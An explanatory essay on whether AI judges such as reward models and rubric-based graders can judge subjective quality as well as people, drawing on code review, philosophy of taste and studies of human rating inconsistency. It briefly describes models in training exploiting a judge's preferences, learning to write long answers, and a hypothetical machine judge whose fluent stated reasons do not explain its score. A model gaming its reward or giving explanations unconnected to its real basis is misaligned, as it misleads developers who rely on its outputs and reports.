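# Teaching machines to judge quality: whether an AI's subjective judgements can be as good as a person's

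## What is a subjective judgement of quality, and why would a machine have to make one?

A subjective judgement of quality is a verdict on how good something is that depends partly on the responses of those who judge, and that no agreed procedure can prove. Teachers make such judgements when they mark essays, editors when they choose between two drafts, and programmers when they read a colleague's code. AI developers now build programs that output verdicts of the same kind. Any program that does this is a machine judge, and developers use its verdicts to measure and train other programs. People disagree about how good those verdicts are, and about what "good" could mean for a verdict that nobody can prove.

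Software is a convenient place to start because it involves both things that can be proved and things that can't. Much of the world's shared code grows through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. An outside contributor submits a pull request, and a maintainer, who has authority over the project, reviews it and either merges it into the code or rejects it (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*).

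Suppose an online shop's program has a bug that charges double postage on parcels over twenty kilos. A contributor sends a fix, which is a single function of 150 lines with six nested conditions and variables called `tmp2` and `flag`. It passes all the project's tests, which are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The project's maintainer reads the fix twice, cannot work out why the fourth condition is there, and declines it because whoever has to change the postage rules next year will not be able to follow it either.

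The example is invented but the situation is ordinary. Maintainers do decline code that passes its tests, as METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found when it asked some of them to review such code. And Linus Torvalds (2025), who leads the development of the Linux kernel, refused a whole batch of changes on the project's mailing list partly over one small helper function which, in his view, made any code that used it impossible to understand. (The batch had also arrived late, which did not help.)

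### Three kinds of question

Anyone can run the program to check whether the new code charges the right amount for a 25-kilo parcel. A person who still disagrees after seeing the result has made a mistake.

The maintainer can also say whether she would rather drink coffee or tea while she reviews it, but this is a question of pure liking, so nobody else can correct her.

"Is this code easy to read?" fits neither description. Her answer depends on what happens in her head as she reads, and a colleague might find the same 150 lines easy. But she treats her answer differently from her preference for tea. She gives reasons for it, such as uninformative names and nesting too deep to keep track of, and expects the contributor to accept or answer them. If she is unsure, she asks someone who has looked after the project for longer. Two experienced maintainers may still disagree without either having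 made a factual error.

Philosophers have long drawn the same division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) follows Immanuel Kant in placing judgements of taste midway between empirical judgements and judgements of mere niceness, such as whether one enjoys Canary wine. Expertise alone does not make a judgement one of taste. Professional coffee tasters know what people with ordinary palates will enjoy, but someone who dislikes a prize-winning coffee has made no error.

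Large software companies have to decide which objections count in code review, since thousands of their engineers review one another's work every day. Google's published account of code review describes three approvals that a change needs. Another engineer must agree that the code is understandable and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there, and considers whether the team can maintain it. An engineer with "readability" in the programming language, a status earned through training, must agree that the code follows the language's style and best practices. One person often fills all three roles, but the readability approval is still a clear case of deference to experts, and Google has built it into the permissions of its review tool.

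Google also tells reviewers not to propose an alternative out of personal opinion, though they may propose one that is easier to understand or works more efficiently. This rules out objections based on pure liking, but a judgement of the middle kind is welcome if the reviewer gives a reason for it. On questions of comprehension, Google leans towards the reader. It recommends the maxim that the customer is always right, because later readers will ask the reviewer's questions many times over. It even considers understandable code more important than catching bugs during review.

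Companies have tried to turn the middle kind of question into the checkable kind by writing down rules, but the rules still leave a good deal to the reader's judgement. Google's *Style Guides and Rules* presents the company's conventions as binding, then gives as an example the rule that names be "as descriptive as possible, within reason." A checklist in Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* flags any method with more than three arguments (the inputs that the method takes), which a program could count. But it describes such a method as only "potentially" too complex, so a person still has to look at it. The checklist also includes questions about whether readers can easily understand the code and whether the developer picked good names, which a program has no obvious way to measure.

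A decision to merge also depends on more than quality. Maintainers weigh how well a change fits the project's conventions, design and architecture, but Raskin and colleagues point out that acceptance depends as well on the contributor's reputation and how promptly they respond during review. Any measure of quality based on merge decisions will therefore partly reflect these other factors.

### Why a learning system needs such verdicts

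Machines have to make subjective judgements of quality because of the way developers train them. They wouldn't need to if they only ever had to write code that passes tests.

A language model is a program that generates text, including code, after training on a very large amount of it. Developers improve the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for the same request and some procedure gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to produce more outputs like the high-scoring ones and fewer like the low-scoring ones. Over many thousands of repetitions, the model drifts towards whatever earns reward. The reward is the only signal at this stage of what counts as better, which is why *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls the choice of what to reward, and how much, one of the central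 difficulties of the method.

For some work, the reward is easy to compute and reliable. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against its tests. But as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes, this approach depends on there being a verifiable answer. In the postage example, the tangled 150-line fix passes all the tests, and a clean ten-line fix would get the same score. Training on the tests alone therefore doesn't push a model towards the version a maintainer would want.

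Tests can also be too strict. The tests that come with a pull request are meant to validate that particular change, as OpenAI notes in a discussion of coding benchmarks, so they can fail a sound solution that takes another route. Anyone can check whether code passes a test, but people argue about whether the test captures what they wanted from the code.

The gap is wider outside mathematics and code. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) deals with programs that write feedback on student essays, where no single pass-or-fail rule can determine whether the feedback is good. Feedback can be accurate but useless, or kind but vague, and a reward of one or zero would lose most of these distinctions.

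Developers do ask people to judge quality, and many machine judges are built from the choices people make. But people cannot read everything that a model produces in training. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with written criteria, includes a demonstration in which training ran for 50 steps, with 32 requests per step and eight answers to each request, for a total of 12,800 answers. Each request came with more than seven yes-or-no criteria on average, so the run needed roughly 95,000 separate verdicts. A person who spent two minutes on each answer would need over ten working weeks. The model that did the grading cost about twelve dollars. This run used a small model and a few hundred requests, and commercial training is far larger.

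The same shortage of readers appears once the models are in use. Software maintainers already had more pull requests than they could comfortably review before language models arrived, and now a contributor who knows a project only superficially can generate a change in minutes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites work by Duma and colleagues which found that many AI-written pull requests got no review, and that automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that did happen. Code review therefore already relies partly on machine judgements, whether or not anyone has shown that they are good enough.

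This is hard to reconcile with a view now popular in the technology industry, that taste will be left to people once machines do the rest. In *Why We Like Things*, Nguyen collects examples of this view (Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, calls taste "a new core skill") and then puts it to the literary scholar Leif Weatherby. Weatherby answers that language models already incorporate judgements of taste, from the literary criticism in their training text to the ratings people give their responses. He is surely right on that narrow point, because a model that trains on people's ratings has absorbed somebody's taste. It is much harder to say whose taste it was and how well the model has absorbed it.

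### How to build a machine judge

Both of the usual methods start from people, called raters, who score or compare items. A diner who gives a restaurant four stars out of five is a rater. A panel is a group of raters whose verdicts are combined, as when a skating competition averages its judges' marks. In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses the better of two items instead of scoring each one. Opticians use pairwise comparisons when they flip between two lenses and ask which is clearer, because few patients could score either lens out of ten.

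Developers can train a machine judge on people's choices. A chat service shows users two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The developers collect many thousands of these choices and train a program, called a reward model, to give higher numbers to the answers that people picked. The reward model can then score any new answer, including answers that no person has read, and developers use those scores to train another model. The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to say what makes an answer good. The maintainer in the example may well recognise unreadable code without being able to list everything that makes it so, but her choices still reflect what she knows.

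The alternative is to instruct a general language model in words. Someone who pastes two cover letters into a chatbot and asks which is clearer has used a model judge. The instructions can be that loose, or they can contain a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for marking an item. A teacher's marking sheet that gives separate points for argument, evidence and spelling is a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method, explains that the term comes from education. It distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide quality. An analytic rubric has a separate score for each dimension, such as clarity or accuracy. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no items, so the grader decides only whether something is present, not how much of it there is. The survey treats a single overall mark, with no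 breakdown, as a forerunner of the rubric.

A program turns a rubric into a reward by adding up the points earned and dividing by the total available. Suppose a rubric for the postage fix gives five points if the code charges the right amount, three if a newcomer could explain every condition, and two if the names describe what they hold. The 150-line version earns only the first five points, for a reward of 0.5. The ten-line version earns all ten, for a reward of 1.0. The rubric gives different scores to two versions that had the same test results, provided the model judge can tell what a newcomer could explain.

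A rubric's usefulness depends heavily on whatever applies it, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* acknowledges, and also on whether its author managed to put the standard into words. Chen and colleagues criticise reward models because a single number offers little insight into why an output succeeded or failed. *Beyond Score Prediction* adds that people's preferences are highly subjective and that a system in training may learn to exploit them.

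Another weakness of scoring items one at a time, whether a person or a machine does it, is that two good essays may both get eight out of ten even though any reader would prefer one of them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) therefore has its model judge compare outputs in pairs, using explicit written principles. A developer can thus combine pairwise comparison and a written rubric in the same judge.

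### What a machine judge is for

Developers use these judges to measure systems and to train them. A company that wants to know whether its new model writes more clearly than the old one can have a judge grade a thousand answers from each and compare the totals. In training, the judge's score serves as the reward. *Autorubric* uses the same per-criterion grades for evaluation and as the reward in its training demonstration.

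If a judge that overrates long answers is used only to measure a model, the company gets a misleading figure but the model doesn't change. If that judge supplies the reward in training, however, the model learns to write long answers. It therefore makes sense to grade the results of training with a different model from the one that supplied the reward, as *Autorubric* did.

Whether such a judge could stand in for the maintainer depends on three things. The first is how anyone would specify her standard to it, when she cannot fully state it herself and Google's own style guide uses the phrase "within reason." The second is whether the machine's verdicts match those of human raters, who do not always agree with each other. The third is what "better" means here. Suppose two experienced maintainers read the postage fix, one would merge it and the other would not, and the machine outputs "decline."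 Nobody can call that verdict right, wrong, or better than either maintainer's without first defining what makes a verdict right or better.

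## Can one subjective judgement be better than another?

Of the two maintainers who disagree about the postage fix, Priya would decline it and Tom would merge it. One could end their argument by saying that each has only reported how the code struck them, and that nobody can be wrong about that. If that is all their judgements are, a machine judge can't be better or worse than either of them, and there is no point in comparing it with people. Philosophers have argued over this position for centuries, mostly using poems, paintings and wine as examples, and many have looked for reasons to reject it.

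### Hume's good critics

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume denies that all tastes are equal, though he agrees that beauty belongs to the mind and not to the object. The opposing view, as he presents it, is that only one of a thousand opinions on a matter of fact can be true, but a thousand different feelings about the same object can all be right, because a feeling doesn't refer to anything beyond itself. Hume replies that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton is like thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife. He says people treat tastes as equal only when the two works are close in merit.

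He also noticed that people can agree on words while disagreeing about cases. Everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but critics disagree when they turn to particular books. Similarly, Priya and Tom would both agree that code should be readable.

Hume's main example is a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine in a large cask. Both find it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The bystanders laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume takes the story to show that something in the object causes the taste, even though the taste is in the taster, and that some people can detect smaller amounts of it than others. The kinsmen would have been the better tasters even if nobody had emptied the cask, though they would have found it harder to convince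 anyone.

The key confirms that there was iron in the wine, but not that a hint of iron makes wine worse. Hume relies on general rules of art to show that, and he takes these rules to be observations of what has pleased people in many countries and ages. A critic facing a stubborn opponent states a rule, gives examples in which the opponent himself feels its effect, and then shows that the same rule covers the disputed case. Priya could do this with Tom by reminding him of an older function whose nested conditions made him lose an afternoon, and then pointing to the same construction in the postage fix.

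For Hume, a good critic has five qualities: good sense, delicacy (the ability to notice small ingredients), practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He defines the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of such critics, so no single expert can supply it. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* points out that Hume therefore offers two standards, the rules and the verdict, and leaves readers to work out how they fit together.

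Good critics can still differ without either being at fault. Hume suggests that a reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and he calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable." His theory therefore allows that Priya or Tom might be a bad judge, but doesn't require it.

The usual objection is that the theory is circular, because it defines good works as those that good critics approve of, and good critics as those who approve of good works. Hume saw the problem and replied that whether a critic is qualified is a question of fact. We can find out how much code Tom has reviewed, how many projects he has worked on, and whether he is related to the contributor, without judging the fix itself.

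This reply works for practice, comparison and prejudice, but delicacy is harder. Hume writes that the best way to establish it is to appeal to models that nations and ages have agreed to admire. A critic then qualifies by admiring Homer, and Homer qualifies because centuries of people admired him, though nobody checked their qualifications. This is still circular, though the circle is much wider. It breaks only where there is something like the key, a fact that anyone can check the critic's remark against, and code has more such facts than poetry does.

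Another objection is that even if the critics Hume describes exist, it isn't clear why anyone else should care what they like. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's standard. A woman who enjoys thrillers and is bored by Virgil, for example, has no obvious reason to switch to Virgil. Levinson's answer is roughly that works which have stood the test of time have shown they can reward people greatly, and that critics who fully appreciate those works are good guides to what else might do so. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* follows him in treating a standard as a prediction, which people want so that they can know which works will please them most.

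But a prediction about what pleases a trained critic tells us what will please her only if she is willing to train and is like the critic in the ways that matter. Hume's own remark about Ovid and Tacitus suggests that she may differ in those ways. The question is easier to answer for code review. Tom should care what good readers of code think of the function because the postage rules will change, and people like them will have to edit it.

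### Verdicts without a rule

Immanuel Kant thought that Hume's kind of evidence could never support the claim people make when they call something beautiful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a judgement of taste must be both subjective, resting on the judge's own pleasure, and universal, claiming everyone's agreement. In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant grants that people agree a good deal even about food and drink, and that a host who pleases all his guests has a kind of taste. But the host's rules are only general, like anything people learn from experience. Kant writes that the universal validity of a judgement of beauty can't rest on "a collection of votes" or follow from concepts.

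Kant's own explanation relies on the idea of interest, meaning a personal stake in the thing. A programmer who admires a piece of code because she wrote it has a reason that nobody else shares. If her pleasure doesn't depend on any such private condition, it must come from conditions present in everyone, so she may expect others to feel it too. *Universality without Normativity* traces this step in Kant's text. The step is open to doubt because people may also differ in ways unrelated to a personal stake, such as age or memory. Two readers with no stake in the code could still respond differently to six nested conditionals in it.

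Kant's account doesn't apply neatly to software, because code serves a purpose and he treated judgements of usefulness separately from judgements of beauty. But his contrast is still useful for thinking about a machine judge trained on people's votes. At best, such a machine would have the host's skill of knowing what will please most of the guests.

Kant also argues that applying an objective rule takes a further act of judgement, to decide whether the case falls under the rule. This difficulty affects every rubric. The rubric for the postage fix gave points for descriptive names, but a person or program still has to decide whether `flag` is descriptive.

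The philosopher Frank Sibley argued in more detail that there can't be rules for such judgements. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) divides remarks about a work into two groups. Anyone with normal eyesight can tell that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved, but telling that it is delicate takes taste, by which he means an ability to notice things. The delicacy depends on the colour and the curve, and people rightly mention them as reasons. But no list of such features, however long, can prove that an unseen vase is delicate.

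He contrasts this with a word like "intelligent." It has no fixed definition, but if a man masters facts quickly, follows difficult instructions and solves chess problems, at some point nobody can deny that he is intelligent. No such point exists for "delicate," because slim, pale things can also be merely insipid. A regular metre can strengthen one poem and make another monotonous, just as a colour that makes one painting succeed may spoil another.

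Sibley does allow rules that exclude an aesthetic quality. A painting that consists of one or two pale bars on a fawn background can't be garish, and anyone who thinks it might be has misunderstood the word. He also admits a few exceptions, mostly for ugliness, where a description can establish that a quality is present. A description of a face with one rheumy eye, a wart-covered nose and a greenish pallor may be enough to show that it's hideous.

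If Sibley is right, criteria that a program can count will never guarantee a quality such as elegance. A function could have three arguments, short lines and no nesting, and still be muddled. But countable criteria can screen out bad work, and a rubric can still use words such as "clear" if whoever applies it can tell what is clear. Some of programmers' words may also be closer to "intelligent" than to "delicate." If nine newcomers out of ten can explain every condition in a function after one reading, it would be odd to deny that the function is readable. Sibley's argument doesn't rule out this evidence, because it comes from readers rather than from a list of the code's features.

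His view of learning from examples poses more of a problem for machine judgement. He argues that people learn words like "graceful" from examples, with the help of someone who points, compares, repeats and uses metaphors, but that they don't learn a set of principles this way. He then imagines a man with no sensitivity who studies many cases, works out generalisations and often says the right thing. When this man calls a vase delicate, he has guessed that it is but hasn't seen it, and a slight change in the vase could make his calculations wrong.

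The description fits a reward model quite well. But how often such a guesser would be wrong is an empirical question, which an argument about the meaning of words can't answer. Sibley holds that delicacy depends on visible features, so there could be a pattern for a program to learn even if no person can state it. He denies that the obstacle is just complexity, but his point is about what entitles someone to call a vase delicate. A machine might lack that entitlement and still pick out the delicate vase 95% of the time. Whether a machine that felt nothing would then be judging the vase is a separate dispute.

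Sibley (2001), in *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, also distinguishes judgements such as "delicate" from verdicts, which are purely evaluative. "Hard to follow" is a judgement like "delicate", whereas "decline" is a verdict. Priya and Tom could agree that the postage fix is hard to follow and still disagree about whether to merge it.

### When neither side has made a mistake

Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defends the idea that, in some disputes, neither judge is better than the other. He defines such a dispute as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He writes that most people think this happens, at least on matters of taste.

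A short proof appears to show that when two people disagree on a matter of taste, one of them must be mistaken. Suppose Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity believes that he isn't. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake either way.

Kölbel rejects the solution that Olivia means only that she prefers Matisse, which would mean the two women aren't disagreeing. In his example, he believes on Monday both that Matisse is better and that he prefers Matisse. He then studies the paintings again and changes his mind. On Wednesday he thinks that his first belief was false but his second was true, since he did prefer Matisse on Monday. The two beliefs must therefore be different.

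His own solution is to make truth relative to a perspective, which he treats as a function that assigns truth or falsity to each claim. A person is then mistaken if they believe something that is untrue from their own perspective. Olivia and Felicity can have different perspectives on painting, so both can be right. But if one person is right about how many chairs are in a room, anyone who disagrees is wrong.

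There are other ways to save the intuition. In *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, Hu (2020) argues that in at least some of these cases one party believes something false, but both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. Kölbel finds views of this kind puzzling, because a person would have to do everything right and still arrive at a falsehood. Both accounts, though, draw attention to how each person reached the verdict, which an observer can often examine even when they can't determine the right answer.

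Relativism works well for disagreements like whether sardines are tasty, where further investigation would be silly, but it works badly for judgements of workmanship. Suppose a joiner puts up a kitchen shelf with screws that are too short for the weight of the plates. The customer, who hasn't looked underneath, thinks it's a good job, and his neighbour thinks it's a bad one. The customer would be the first to complain if the plates fell, so he is mistaken by his own standards, and relativism doesn't make his judgement correct. Kölbel allows for this, since he holds only that some disagreements about taste are faultless. His example is a man who misjudges which of two film stars is prettier because he has forgotten what one of them looked like.

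Kölbel's account can also deal with a customer who insists that falling plates don't count against a shelf. Someone who calls chocolate ice cream delicious but has no inclination to eat it hasn't mastered the word "delicious," and this customer seems not to have mastered "good job."

Many harder cases fall between sardines and shelves. In *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, Baker (2014) gives the example of two people who disagree about whether Mozart or Beethoven was the better composer. Code review is probably another such case. *Disagreement Relativism and Doxastic Revision* offers a way to tell whether a disagreement is faultless. If it is, the fact that someone disagrees never makes it rationally necessary for either side to change their mind. Reviewers don't behave as if that were true of their disagreements. When Tom hears that Priya would decline the fix, he has a reason to reread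 it in case he missed something. He might then conclude that they want different things from code, but he can't assume so at the start.

### Whose eye is it?

Hume's critics need practice and wide comparison, which take time and money, and Kant's ideal viewer needs to set aside what things are for. In *Distinction*, Bourdieu (1984) argues that these abilities are class advantages that have come to seem natural. People's preferences in painting, music and literature closely follow their level of education and, after that, their social origin. He writes that "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier," so people who call a song vulgar also show which group they belong to.

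He surveyed 1,217 people in France in the 1960s and asked them to pick their three favourites from a list of sixteen pieces of music. Among working-class respondents with the least schooling, 65% chose the *Blue Danube* waltz and 1% chose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Among upper-class respondents with the most selective qualifications, about 12% chose the waltz and about 30% chose the Bach.

Even expert standards change over time. Bourdieu describes the merchants who commissioned paintings in fifteenth-century Italy, practised buyers who had compared many pictures. They wanted value for money and judged a painting partly by how expensive its colours were, with gold and ultramarine ranked highest. A modern gallery visitor who looks only at form has been trained differently.

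This is a serious problem for the joint verdict. If the critics all attended similar schools, they may agree only because they were taught to. Google's readability approval may have the same problem. Two engineers who have it may object to the same line of code because it's confusing, or because they took the same course.

But a judgement isn't wrong just because somebody learned to make it. Radiologists also learn to spot tumours on scans through training. Bourdieu himself describes how trained viewers can identify styles that untrained viewers miss. Training can give people a preference, an ability to detect things, or both. We can tell these apart by checking whether the experts' verdicts predict anything that matters to people without the training. If programmers from different backgrounds make more errors in the code that Google's reviewers dislike, those reviewers have noticed something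 more than a breach of house style.

### Six tests of a better judgement

These writers disagree about what taste is, but their arguments support several of the same reasons for trusting one judge over another. Six of these can serve as tests. None of the writers set them out this way, so some entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Test | Who gives grounds for it | Who limits it, and how |
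|---|---|---|
| The judge repeats the verdict on the same item | Hume, who distrusts a hurried first reading; Kölbel, since an unchanged perspective should give an unchanged answer | Bourdieu: a class habit is also very stable |
| The judge notices real differences | Hume, with the key; Sibley, since delicacy depends on visible features; Kölbel, with the forgotten face; Bourdieu, on trained eyes | Sibley: noticing the features doesn't settle whether the thing is delicate |
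| Irrelevant influences don't change the verdict | Hume, on prejudice; Kant, for whom the least interest makes a judgement partial | Bourdieu: nobody sees without some social training |
| The judge gives reasons that others can check | Hume, on rules and examples; Sibley, on how critics point things out | Kant and Sibley: reasons can't prove a judgement of taste |
| The verdict holds up on reflection | Hume, who writes that florid beauties please at first and soon pall; Kölbel, with the second look at Matisse | Bourdieu: reflection draws on the same upbringing |
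| The verdict anticipates later informed opinion | Hume, on Homer's lasting fame; Levinson | Kant: later votes are still votes; Kölbel: later judges may have another perspective |

Developers can apply all six tests to a machine, although some need adapting. Suppose a colleague of Priya and Tom tests them both, along with a machine judge that also declined the postage fix.

The colleague waits three weeks, then hides the fix among twenty other changes. Priya declines it again. Tom, who had wanted to merge it, now declines it too and can't say what changed, which weakens his first verdict. Changing his mind would have counted in his favor if he had learned something in between, because Hume expected a second reading to be better than the first. The machine declines the fix every time, but this is weak evidence, because a program that always rejects the longer of two files would be just as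 consistent. So the colleague also gives the machine copies that differ in ways no reader would care about, such as an extra blank line at the end.

Next the colleague needs a fact that can confirm one of the judgements, as the key in the cask did for Sancho's kinsmen. Priya had complained that she couldn't work out why the fourth condition was there. The colleague finds that it can never take effect, because the third condition has already caught every parcel that would meet it. Anyone can confirm this by running the code. Like the kinsmen, Priya had noticed a real defect before she could explain it, and Tom had missed it. The colleague deletes the useless condition from one copy and asks the machine to score both versions. It gives them the same score, which is a bad sign, but she would need to try this with many functions and many planted defects before she drew any conclusion.

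She tests for irrelevant influence by taking the contributor's name off the fix. Tom admits that he had recognised the name and that the contributor had once helped him out of a difficult situation. Whether this is irrelevant depends on what he is judging. Maintainers consider a contributor's reliability when deciding whether to merge, which is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the code is easy to follow. The machine's score stays the same when she removes the name, but drops sharply when she adds thirty lines of helpful comments, which suggests that the machine has been penalising length.

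Then she asks for reasons. Priya names the useless condition and the variable `flag`, which turns out to hold a weight in kilos. Her colleague can check both. Tom says the code "feels solid," which nobody can check. The machine produces a fluent paragraph about unclear names. The colleague can check whether the names really are unclear and whether they affected the score. She gives every variable a good name and runs the machine again. The score doesn't change, so the paragraph was true of the code but didn't explain the score.

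To test reflection, she lets Tom make his best case to Priya. He argues that keeping all the postage rules in one place saves the next person from searching through ten files. Priya thinks about it and agrees, but she still objects to the names and the useless condition, so her verdict changes from "decline" to "merge once these are fixed." A judge passes the test if good arguments change its verdict and bad ones don't. The colleague can run the same test on the machine by giving it Tom's argument on one occasion and a worthless one on another, for instance that the contributor worked all weekend. The machine fails if it softens its verdict equally for both.

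The last test takes a year. When the carrier changes its weight bands, a newcomer has to edit the function. If she needs two days and introduces a bug, that supports Priya's original complaint, but only slightly, since the newcomer may just be slow. With two hundred functions and several newcomers, the colleague could work out whose verdicts had best predicted the trouble. Some of the newcomers would need to have trained elsewhere, to meet Bourdieu's objection. The machine can take this test on equal terms with the people, because it only has to record its verdicts in advance. But code that reviewers decline never gets used, so to learn how it would have aged, the project would have to merge some changes that its judges disliked, or ask newcomers to practise on them.

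In this invented case, Priya is a better judge than Tom, and the machine is a worse judge than its verdict suggested. Comparing only the verdicts on the postage fix would have shown a perfect match between the machine and Priya, but the machine apparently agreed with her because the fix was long.

Tom could easily have repeated his verdict, noticed the useless condition, ignored the name and given checkable reasons, and still preferred to merge the fix because he cares more about getting customers their refunds this week than about next year's edits. He and Priya would then be like Hume's readers of Ovid and Tacitus. None of the six tests could show that one judgement was better than the other, and nobody could fault a machine for agreeing with either.

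## How consistent are human judges?

When Tom reread the postage fix after three weeks, he reversed his verdict and couldn't say why. Researchers have run similar tests on wine tasters, programmers, insurers and scientific reviewers, and found that they often contradict themselves or their colleagues. Anyone who claims that a machine judges quality as well as a person needs these measurements to know how well a person does.

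### The same item, judged twice

The strictest test of consistency is to have a judge score the same item more than once without knowing it. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, did this with 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted a series of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave one sample a bronze and another a gold.

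Differences in taste between judges can't explain this, because the same person was tasting the same wine. The format may be part of the cause, since tasting 30 wines would tire anyone's palate, but competitions award medals under those conditions.

Programmers are no more consistent at estimating hours than tasters are at judging wine. For *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced consultants to estimate how long programming tasks would take them, in three sessions about a month apart. Six of the tasks came up twice, with the same descriptions. On average, the larger of a consultant's two estimates exceeded the smaller by 71%, and the median gap was 50%. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task the first time and 30 the second. The study was small, and an estimate of hours is a forecast rather than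 a judgement of quality.

Few professionals knowingly judge the same case twice, so researchers more often give one case to several people. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did this at an insurance company, where underwriters set the price of each policy. He told Frueh (2022), in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, that he first asked the executives how far apart two underwriters would be on the same case, and the most common answer was 10%. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for the staff who decide how much to pay out on a claim, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, a review of *Noise*, the book Kahneman wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

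NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, relies on volunteer reviewers to choose which papers to accept. In 2014 its chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, tested the consistency of these choices by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that went through the whole process, or 26%. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%. The acceptances drew more attention, because each committee had rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. That share is higher than 26% because the committees rejected most papers and agreed about most of those rejections.

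By 2021 the conference received more than five times as many papers, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more erratic. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers and found no sign of this. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The 23% slightly understates the disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

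Reviewers agreed least about the best work. In 2021 one set of committees recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists, when chance alone would have produced about one. Cortes and Lawrence also counted how many citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. They found that reviewers' scores correlated with citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and citations are a crude measure of merit. Still, Hodgson's wine judges were also more consistent about what they disliked. A machine judge may therefore match people well when separating bad work from decent work, and much less well when picking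 the best of several good pieces.

### Why verdicts differ

Suppose Priya scores every function one point lower than Tom does. She is harsher, which is a difference in level. She may also care more about names while Tom cares more about keeping related rules in one place, so they rank the same functions differently. This is a difference in stable personal taste, so they would disagree in the same way next month. Either of them might also give the same function a six on Monday and an eight on Thursday without being able to justify the change, which is rater noise.

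Slides published by the National Academies divide the variation the same way, using Kahneman's terms level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. He counts all three as noise, so a profession can be very noisy in his sense even if its members never contradict themselves. The distinction matters because only some of this variation is error.

Rater noise is always error, since nobody can stand by two opposite verdicts on the same code.

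Differences in level, meaning how strictly each person scores overall, are errors when the scores feed into one decision, since a student shouldn't fail an essay because she got a strict marker. They are also the easiest differences to correct, by subtracting each marker's average, as long as all the markers saw work of similar quality. But a strict software maintainer may have thought carefully about how good code must be before she accepts it, and the correction would then erase a real opinion.

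Whether stable taste counts as error depends on what the judgement is for. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman defines noise as variability "where you don't want it" and accepts that people often want a range of opinions. Two friends can recommend different restaurants without either doing anything wrong, but two judges who impose different sentences for the same crime have treated somebody unfairly, because a court's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case.

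Courts are not very consistent. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, asked American federal judges to sentence offenders in the same sixteen hypothetical cases of robbery or fraud. According to Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average, when the mean sentence was seven years. The cases were only a few lines long, and nobody was going to prison. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* describes a more realistic test, a Polish examination in which 232 candidates for judicial posts spent six and a half hours on the same court file of over 100 pages, with their careers at stake. The University of Cambridge reports that 54% of them chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two randomly chosen candidates would have agreed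 on the type of punishment only about 39% of the time.

Consistency matters more in code review than in judging restaurants, but less than in court. A contributor can fairly complain if the decision on her fix depends on which maintainer opens it first. But if every maintainer had the same taste, the project would always reject the same kinds of contribution. Cortes and Lawrence defend some variation among reviewers for this reason.

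They also tried to measure how much each source contributes. They treated each of about 6,000 review scores as a sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's usual harshness or generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variance, a standard measure of spread, was 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for level and 1.27 for individual opinion. After the correction for level, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

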